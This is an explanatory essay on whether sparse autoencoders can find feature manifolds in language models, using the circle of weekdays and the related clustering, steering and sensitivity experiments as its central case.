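# Are sparse autoencoders the right tool for finding feature manifolds in language models?

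## What are features, sparse autoencoders and feature manifolds?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People choose its architecture and training data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it without labeling what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a model's internal states represent and how the model computes with them. Its most widely used form of dictionary learning is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few directions in space. Some families of concepts, though, seem to form shapes. The seven days of the week, for example, lie in calendar order around a circle. Researchers disagree about whether an SAE, which works with directions, finds such a circle, breaks it up or misses it.

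### Activations and directions

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and reports that it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations each have 2,304 numbers.

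There is no reason to expect any one of those numbers to mean something. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The rotation preserves the angles between directions and the distances between points.

The linear representation hypothesis is a guess about that geometry. On this view a model represents each concept (a property or thing a person can name, such as Monday or redness) as a direction, and an activation is a sum of the few directions that apply at that moment. The version most people have in mind comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ and have directions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, the activation is

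$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

A feature here is a component of the activation that represents something. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues are also tentative about theirs. After considering three definitions, they settle on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

The evidence that models represent features as directions goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that a layer can pick out a feature that lies along one in a single step, by taking a dot product, while a more complicated encoding would need several steps.

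How much to believe the linear representation hypothesis depends on how strongly it is stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The weekday circle counts against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because finding features that are not directions doesn't show that no features are. The survey found 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. A large share of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as the SAE, without testing it.

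### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, but a language model with a few thousand dimensions presumably represents far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model does this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between features.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a space of $n$ dimensions contains at least $e^{c\varepsilon^2 n}$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are within $\varepsilon$ of zero, where $c$ is a constant.

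The same text shows the crosstalk with five directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart like the points of a pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, reading feature 1 with a dot product gives $1 + \cos 72° = 1.31$ instead of 1. If feature 2 were absent, the reading would be exact. If feature 3, which is 144° away, were present instead of feature 2, the reading would drop to 0.19. Two dimensions are far more crowded than two thousand, but the example shows why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that any given feature is absent most of the time.

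Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is "very unclear" how far such results apply to real networks.

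How well features can be recovered also depends on the method used to read them out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory, starting from the simplest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With one simple non-linear step added, the unexplained share goes to zero as the features get sparser.

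### What a sparse autoencoder does

If activations are sparse sums of directions from a large set, the obvious next step is to recover those directions. This is called dictionary learning, and an SAE is one way to do it that takes little compute. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the standard design. An SAE is made of units called latents, and it usually has many more of them than the activation has dimensions. Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$.

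The encoder comes first. For each latent it takes the dot product of the activation with $e_i$, adds the bias, and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

In a well-trained SAE nearly all of these come out as zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$:

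$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate. Other designs use a different penalty or cap the number of active latents.

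An invented example with two dimensions and three latents shows the trade-off. Let the activation be $x = (3, 4)$, the constant vector zero, and the decoder directions $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder gives scores of −1, −2 and 4.9. After the ReLU only $C$ is active, and the decoder returns $4.9 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92)$. The squared error is $0.06^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.01$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.49, for a total loss of 0.50. Using $A$ with strength 3 and $B$ with strength 4 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty alone would be 0.70, so the total loss is lower with $C$ despite its small error.

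Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

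Many papers, including that one, call an SAE's latents "features", which assumes that the latents match the features in the model. Whether they do is an open question. Shi and colleagues cite a result that is awkward for this assumption: SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Principal components, patching and steering

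Three other techniques come up constantly in work on shapes.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the activations against two of these components gives a two-dimensional picture of a high-dimensional space. The components are ordered only by variance. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran PCA on activations from sentences that named both a clock time and a weekday. The first component mostly tracked the time, and the ring of weekdays appeared in the second and third.

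Activation patching tests whether a model uses what such a picture shows. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces part of an activation with its value from another input (for example, Monday's value with Thursday's), and checks whether the output changes to match the second input.

Steering means changing an activation to change the output, usually by adding a vector. To steer from Monday to Thursday, Gupta and colleagues subtract the average activation for Monday from the average for Thursday and add the difference to the model's activation. Templeton and colleagues steered with single latents. When they turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote more about the bridge.

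### Feature manifolds

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) defines feature manifolds as low-dimensional submanifolds of the activation space that correspond to a specific concept. In plainer words, a feature manifold is a shape with few dimensions, often curved, on which the activations for one family of concepts lie. The standard example is the weekday circle, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found in two small language models. Number the days from Monday, $d = 0$, to Sunday, $d = 6$. In an idealised version, day $d$ sits at the point

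$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

which puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on back round to Monday. These two coordinates belong to a plane inside the activation space. Two perpendicular unit vectors, each with thousands of entries, mark out the plane, and whatever else the activation represents lies mostly in other directions. On a perfectly regular ring, neighbouring days would be 51.4° apart. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of about 44° to 60° in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so the real ring is somewhat lopsided.

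Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to the statistics of text, using the months as an example. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, not on which two they are. They prove that simple word-vector models trained on statistics with this symmetry place the words at cosine and sine coordinates, and they find the same circle of months inside Gemma 2 2B.

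A pair of coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, might be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. The circle seems to meet this definition. Its coordinates satisfy $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, so knowing one fixes the other up to its sign, and rotating the axes does not make them independent.

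They adjust the superposition hypothesis to fit. An activation is still a sparse sum, but each term may now be a point in a small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same picture as a sum of points on manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin. The paper calls the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope". The word has a strict meaning in mathematics, but in this literature it means a curved, low-dimensional arrangement that activations appear to lie on, and seven points alone do not establish a curve.

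The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so calling it a "non-linear" feature, as people often do, can mislead. Two dot products give the coordinates, and the circle adds to other features as any direction would. (Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts further, weaker waves in other dimensions, so the ring in real data is not quite flat.) But no single direction captures the circle. If we project the idealised days onto the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday both land at 0.62. A tilted axis can give all seven days different values, but projecting a loop onto a line always folds it, so days from opposite sides of the ring end up next to each other.

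Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formulation, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale linearly. He thinks the second matters much more, and that most interpretability work could accommodate multidimensional features with little change. On this account, every point on a manifold has its own ray, and distance from zero represents intensity. Monday therefore has a direction, but so does every other point on the circle, so there are infinitely many directions and no obvious reason to prefer the seven for the days of the week.

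When writers place the circles in "embedding space", they mostly mean the model's hidden layers. The term is confusing because it sounds like the input table, where each token has one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that people often call residual stream vectors "the embedding". Lee and colleagues write of "hidden embedding vectors", and their table lists the weekday and month circles under intermediate layers. Engels and colleagues show circles at layer 7 of GPT-2 and layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues find the days in calendar order at every layer they checked in Llama 3.1 8B, from 2 to 28.

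Circles also occur in true word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. In the embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, May is out of place among the months because its vector also has to represent the verb "may". Gemma's hidden layers use the surrounding sentence to distinguish the month from the verb, so May appears in its expected place.

An SAE takes these hidden activations and returns a list of directions. Its loss depends on how well the active directions add up to the activation and on how strongly they fire. Reordering the latents does not change the loss. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the weekday circle is interesting because its seven vectors come in order, not because they resemble one another, and a list of directions leaves that order out. What, then, does an SAE do with a shape that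 no single direction can represent?

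## How was the circle of weekdays found?

People were speculating about feature manifolds before anyone had seen one in a language model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson discussed why earlier researchers had found about ten neurons for curve orientation in vision models, each responding to its own range of orientations. The possible orientations form a circle, so a network could represent them with only two neurons, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Olah and Batson set up a toy network with data from a circle, varied how finely it had to distinguish neighbouring angles, and saw signs that the network divided the circle into discrete units. They called the results "extremely preliminary".

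Later that year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a related puzzle in *Towards Monosemanticity* when they trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They named this feature splitting. Their main explanation was that the model has many very similar features, which a small SAE represents with a single latent. But they also raised the possibility of higher-dimensional "feature manifolds", some of which would have no unique description as a finite set of one-dimensional features. If so, splitting could continue indefinitely, because another direction always fits between two neighbours, and there may be no correct number of latents. They discussed this in only a few sentences and had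 no example of such a manifold.

Engels and colleagues supplied one the following year. The first draft of their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), started the discussion about what "linear" means, which includes Olah's reply. The published title has "One-Dimensionally Linear" instead. Researchers had already found circles in neural networks. Small networks trained only on modular addition (clock arithmetic) arrange numbers in circles, and GPT-2's token position vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. The weekday circle was different because it represented a concept from ordinary text.

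### When is a feature really two-dimensional?

Irreducibility, the requirement that a feature not split into independent parts or parts that never occur together, has an exact definition. Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function $f$ that takes some subset of the model's inputs to points in a space of $d$ dimensions. Over a large body of text, those points form a cloud with some probability distribution $p$. The feature is reducible if there is a rotation $R$ and a shift $c$,

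$$f \mapsto Rf + c = (a, b)$$

that splits the coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways.

The feature is separable if the two groups are statistically independent:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Latitude and longitude are the paper's example of a separable feature. A Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, is always separable, because positions along its long and short axes are independent.

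The feature is a mixture if some of the points lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space and the rest lie elsewhere:

$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b)$$

Here $w$ is the share of points in the slice, and $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is zero for all of those points. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because breeds such as poodle and beagle would then be separate features that never occur together.

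A continuous circle is neither separable nor a mixture, so it is irreducible. Under the strict definitions, seven exact points are reducible because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the data, which makes the set a mixture. Real activations are noisy and never satisfy either equation exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definitions with two scores.

The separability index is

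$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing $a$ tells you about $b$. It is zero when they are independent. The minimum is over all rotations, so a high $S$ means that no choice of axes makes the coordinates anywhere near independent. For a flat cloud, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 rotation angles, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid each time, and estimated the mutual information from the counts.

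The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

For a flat cloud, $M_\varepsilon$ is the share of points that a narrow straight band covers when placed at the best angle and position. $\varepsilon$, which they set to 0.1, fixes the band's width relative to how far the points spread around its centre line. They searched for the best band by gradient descent, adjusting its position in small steps. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$.

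A perfect weekday ring, with seven equally common days at regular spacing, would have an $M_\varepsilon$ of 0.29, because the best band covers two of the seven days. Its $S$ would be about 1.95 bits, at a rotation where six of the days pair up on one axis, as Tuesday and Sunday do at 0.62. The weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 had an $M_\varepsilon$ of 0.475 and an $S$ of 0.95 bits. Nearly half of its points fit inside one narrow band, so it is much messier than the ideal, but it still scored better on both measures than a typical cluster.

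### Why one circle should take up many latents

A single latent can't represent a circle. Two are enough to span its plane, but Engels and colleagues expected the sparsity penalty to make an SAE use many more.

An SAE could represent the idealised ring of radius 1 with only two latents, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because of the ReLU, these latents alone can only reach points up and to the right of the origin. The SAE can reach the whole ring only if its constant vector moves the starting point to somewhere like (−1, −1). Monday, at (1, 0), then needs strengths of 2 and 1, and the strengths add up to 2 on average over the seven days. If the SAE instead had a latent pointing straight at each day, it would need no shift, and each day would need only a single latent of strength 1. The constant vector also applies to every activation, so in the two-latent solution both latents would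 have to fire on text unrelated to weekdays, just to cancel the shift.

Engels and colleagues checked this in a toy setting by training SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With two latents, both had to fire on every point, and the SAE used its constant vector to centre the circle. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some of them fired on any given point. Nothing in the data favoured one arrangement of the ten directions over another, so there was no natural set for the SAE to find.

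Later work on real models supports the expectation of many latents, but not of one latent per value. According to *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a page by the interpretability company Goodfire, SAE latents cover regions of a manifold that differ in size and location. On a manifold of temperatures, for instance, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

Engels and colleagues could search for the circle because many latents represented it, and latents that point to neighbouring places on a ring have similar directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It is 0.62 for neighbours on an evenly spaced weekday ring and usually close to 0 for unrelated directions.

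### Clustering the directions

The method groups a trained SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity. In the simplest version, Engels and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is above some threshold and treat each connected group as a cluster. Comparing Monday and Thursday directly would separate them, because they are almost opposite each other on the ideal circle, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. The method still puts them in the same cluster because links join Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday.

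The next step is to run the SAE on a large number of activations and rebuild each one from a single cluster $C$, setting all the other latents to zero:

$$r = \sum_{i \in C} f_i d_i$$

The method drops any activation on which no latent in the cluster fires. Activations on weekday names in real text also reflect other things, such as the document's topic, grammar and style, and rebuilding them from only the cluster's latents removes most of that. PCA on the rebuilt activations then shows only how those latents vary together, whereas PCA on the raw activations would show whatever varied most across all the text, where weekdays account for very little of the variation.

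Finally, someone looks at plots of the principal components for a recognisable shape, or a program computes $S$ and $M_\varepsilon$ for them.

Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data. They placed two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and drew each data point from one circle or the other. Almost every working latent in a 64-latent SAE lined up with one of the two planes, clustering sorted the latents correctly, and the rebuilt points reproduced the original circles almost exactly. The test was easy, though, because each point belonged to only one circle, whereas a real activation combines many features. The researchers also told the clustering algorithm to find two groups.

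### The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

For a real model, they began with GPT-2 small, an early, very small OpenAI model, and used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had already trained on its layer 7. They sorted the SAE's roughly 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that uses the similarities between all pairs of items, and looked through plots of about 500 clusters. The three that stood out were one with the days of the week in order around a ring, one with the months of the year, and one with the years of the twentieth century.

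The rings for days and months appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks something like intensity, which sets how far a point lies from the centre of the ring. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone, which fits Olah's account of rays. The years show most clearly in the third and fourth components.

Engels and colleagues repeated the search in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They trained their own SAEs on over a billion tokens, with 65,536 latents each. Spectral clustering was difficult to run on that many latents, so they linked each one to its two closest neighbours and removed any link with a cosine similarity under 0.5. This produced roughly 2,700 clusters at layer 8, and they inspected about 2,000 of them by hand. The days and months turned up again, both in order, but the years did not. They saw no other shape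 that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

The Mistral rings also contained words that nobody had been looking for. Tokens for "weekend" sat between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" sat between December and January. This is better evidence than the order of the days alone, because anyone who looks at enough scatter plots of seven labelled points will eventually see a suggestive pattern, but extra words would be unlikely to land in the right gaps by chance as well.

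The result depended little on the number of neighbours per latent and more on the similarity threshold. A threshold that was too low merged all the latents into one enormous cluster, and one that was too high left each latent alone. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between, which is reassuring about weekdays, but Engels and colleagues could only check the threshold against a cluster they already knew about. A ring with fewer latents spaced further apart might need a different setting, and someone searching for unknown shapes would get no sign that the setting was wrong.

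### Could the scores have found the circles?

The two scores offered a way to check what people had picked out by eye. For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues took flat slices of the rebuilt activations (components 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 5), averaged the scores over the slices, and ranked the clusters by

$$(1 - M_\varepsilon) \times S$$

The cluster of days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Three clusters chosen at random would almost never all rank in the top 3%, so the scores reflect something people recognise as a shape.

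The scores are less convincing as a way of finding shapes without people. Eight clusters outranked the weekdays, the most famous example in this literature. Other high-ranking clusters included one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B". Engels and colleagues thought they saw some grouping by the next token in these two, but did not clearly explain either. The ranking also depends on how one combines the scores. Under an alternative formula, which used a cluster's place on two separate lists, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, so someone who checked only the top 100 would have missed them.

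### Testing the plane that the SAE found

The scores so far describe only how points are distributed, and a model could have a ring in its activations without using it. Engels and colleagues also ran experiments on whether models calculate with the circle. In one of them, which bears directly on the SAE, they tested whether Mistral relies on the plane they had found by clustering latents.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of seven days and seven durations. They took the layer 8 activations for the name of the day and projected them onto the plane from the weekday cluster. The days formed a ring there too. They then fitted a linear map, or probe, from that plane to an ideal circle. This let them move an activation to another day's place on the ring while replacing everything outside the plane with its average over all the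 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a second probe without the SAE, using the top principal components of the prompts' activations.

Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the experimenters move Monday to Thursday's place. If the model relies on the plane, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a difference of $x$ between two logits makes one token $e^x$ times as likely as the other. The experimenters subtract the logit of the new answer, Saturday, from that of the original answer, Wednesday. The result is positive if Wednesday is still more likely and negative if the intervention worked, so lower is better.

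At layer 8, the SAE's plane gave an average of −2.01 and the purpose-built probe gave −2.58. The new answer was therefore typically about 7 times as likely as the old one with the SAE's plane, and about 13 times as likely with the probe. The probe did better, as expected, because it was fitted to exactly these prompts. The SAE's plane still came impressively close, given that it was a by-product of a general-purpose dictionary trained without weekday labels.

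Engels and colleagues then used both probes, fitted at layer 8, unchanged at layer 6. Nearby layers should have similar representations, so a probe fitted to the right plane should still work at layer 6. The SAE's plane gave −2.32, slightly better than at layer 8. The other probe gave 0.029, so the old and new answers were about equally likely and the intervention had not changed the model's preference. They call this "intriguing evidence" that the SAE may be finding truer, or at least more robust, features than their probe.

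"More robust" seems the safer reading. A probe fitted to a small set of near-identical prompts can easily pick up quirks of those prompts at that layer, while an SAE trained on a billion tokens of varied text is less likely to. The comparison may therefore show a weakness of the probe as much as a strength of the SAE, and it covers only one family of concepts in one model. The SAE result also depended on people having already identified the right cluster and chosen which two of its components to use, and fitting the circle required the names of the days.

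### What the SAE contributed, and what people did

Even with those qualifications, this was a success for SAEs. The SAE wasn't trained to group the weekdays, let alone order them, yet Engels and colleagues recovered the order by plotting what a group of its latents produced together. Mendel's objection that a list of directions leaves out the order applies only to someone who reads the latents one at a time. If the useful unit of an SAE is a cluster of latents rather than a single one, explaining a computation in terms of single latents may be a mistake, a concern that Engels and colleagues also raise.

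Someone had to look through about 500 sets of plots for GPT-2 and another 2,000 for Mistral, and each Mistral plot could take up to 20 minutes to compute. The search found five rings, two of them repeats. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether there were few shapes to find or whether their method missed others.

Flat plots are also a poor way to see a shape that needs more than two dimensions. A sphere looks like a filled disc from every side, and a more complicated surface could look like an ordinary blob in every slice. Olah warned in Anthropic's July 2024 update that a clean picture in the first few principal components can mislead. Apparent noise in the remaining components may keep nearby points on the manifold far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

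The weekday ring was unusually easy to recognise. Engels and colleagues coloured each point by its token, everyone knows the order of the days, and researchers already knew to look for circles from earlier work on modular addition. If the same ring had held seven values with no familiar names or order, it would not have stood out among the 500 scatter plots.

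## Is the circle a continuous curve or seven separate points?

A ring of seven points, one for each day of the week, is consistent with two kinds of representation. The model could represent the days on a continuous circle, where a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means something, perhaps midnight. Or it could have seven separate states arranged in calendar order, with no meaningful points between them.

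Whether the circle is a continuous curve or seven separate points affects how well an SAE can describe the days of the week. Seven latents could represent seven points and lose only their order, but a continuous curve has too many points for a finite set of latents to represent one by one.

Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. They don't require a feature to be continuous, but a continuous ring would have helped their case because it would look less like a mixture of separate features. A narrow straight band that covers two of seven evenly spaced points (a share of 0.29) covers only about 0.22 of a full circle.

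### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate values by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for every day of the week. They plotted the activations from layer 30, near the end of the model, in the plane where the seven day names vary most. The "very early" versions were closer to the previous day and the "very late" versions closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

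A summary of the result by IAIFI, a physics and AI institute to which two of the researchers belong, describes time as "a smooth, analog quantity rather than discrete buckets". Two phrases per day are too little evidence for that claim. The plots show a small shift in the right direction, but Engels and colleagues didn't compare it with the effect of phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the model uses the shift.

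Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (May 2026) provide more evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer.

To build a curve from these activations, they first used PCA to reduce each one to 64 numbers. They then averaged the activations by correct answer, so "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday" both counted towards Friday. They joined the resulting seven points with a periodic cubic spline, which runs a separate cubic curve between each pair of neighbours, makes the pieces meet smoothly, and closes the loop. The spline passes exactly through the seven averages, and the rest of the curve is interpolated.

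They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each correct answer they averaged the probabilities of the seven days, plus a catch-all for every other token, and fitted the same kind of spline to the square roots. (With square roots, ordinary distance is a sensible measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers moved the activation through 50 points along the first curve and recorded the output at each. Probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line between the same endpoints, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". In the demonstration from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight line also makes the model predict tokens that aren't days.

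The outputs from the curved path also stayed closer to the output curve, with a cumulative distance of 0.34, compared with 0.93 for the straight line. The comparison isn't exact, because the straight-line runs replaced the entire activation and the curved runs replaced only the 64 components. Wurgaft and colleagues then chose outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line and ended near the activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

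This is good evidence that a curved path steers better than a straight one, but a path through seven discrete states in order would also produce Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, but both curves are interpolated between the days, so the correlation can't show that the model represents anything in those gaps. The distance scores have a similar problem, because they are computed as if the interpolated stretches of the output curve were natural behaviour.

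### Seven dips in sensitivity

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues set out to test the stretches between the points. They use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that points all along a fitted curve correspond to meaningful values of the concept. They argue that supporting it requires showing that real inputs produce the in-between activations, and that moving to an in-between point changes the model's behaviour as an in-between value should.

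Their first experiment relies on activation plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, blended their activations early in GPT-2 Large, and ran the rest of the model on the blend. For some pairs, as the blend moved from one text to the other, the output hardly changed for most of the way and then switched abruptly. If activations from real text tend to sit on plateaus, the places where a model is least sensitive to small changes in its activations are candidates for real states.

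Gupta and colleagues used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They built a ring from averages and a periodic spline, as Wurgaft and colleagues had, but at layer 2 and at the token for the day. They then steered with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the ring. If $\sigma(u)$ is Tuesday's average, this is ordinary steering from one day to another. Other values of $u$ land between days.

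The effect was measured at layer 28, at the end of the sentence. The main experiment avoided calendar questions because they push the model to name a day, which might itself impose seven discrete outcomes. The seven day names together had 74% of the next-token probability after calendar questions and 2% after the sentences used instead.

Equal steps around the ring had very unequal effects in Llama 3.1 8B. The response changed little near each day and a lot between days, so a plot of it looks like a staircase. The researchers also computed the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each number at layer 28 for a tiny change in each number at layer 2. Its overall size had seven minima, one at each day. When they included points inside and outside the ring, the minima formed seven spokes.

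The contrast was much larger for pushes along the ring than for pushes in all directions. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to pushes along the ring at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral 7B and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. For pushes in all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 for Llama and 1.30 for Mistral, and GPT-2 XL showed almost no difference.

The staircase might simply reflect the vocabulary, which has tokens for Monday and Tuesday but none for a point between them. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday tokens from the output and measured again. The effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained.

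### What could the gaps represent?

If the circle were continuous, with time of day filling the gaps between weekdays, Monday's hours should spread over Monday's share of the circle, about 26° on either side of Monday's centre. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. They reproduced the earlier finding that early times shift a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted the days by similar amounts. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

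They also tested whether the small shift within the plane affects the model's predictions. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", worked out the hour it predicted, and steered the activation for "Wednesday". If the circle worked like a dial, moving halfway to Thursday should change the time by something like 12 hours. It changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the direction that separates late from early, after removing the part that runs along the ring, moved the prediction by 1.8 hours towards early or 1.1 hours towards late.

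I find no comparable weakness in this result to the ones in the steering data.

The same token encodes the time of day, and the model uses that information, but it lies in a direction off the ring. The conclusion also doesn't depend on any theory of plateaus.

Points between days might instead represent doubt about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with wording that ranged from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. As the wording approached an even split, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring. Their radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for sentences that expressed certainty about one day, but their angle from the nearest day's spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Averaging the activations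 would have hidden this, because the average of two clusters falls between them even if no activation does.

The evidence on doubt is weaker than that on clock time. For days two apart, the typical offset from the nearest spoke was about 0.2 of the gap between days. If "nearest" means the nearest of all seven spokes, the clustering is loose, since points at random angles would average 0.25. For neighbouring days, which matter most here, the two clusters were too close together to separate cleanly.

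Wurgaft and colleagues had seen a compatible pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They made the model less certain by asking it to add more days, up to 20. The answers formed rings, one for each range of numbers, stacked into a rough cylinder. There too, uncertainty moved activations to a different ring without changing the order of the days.

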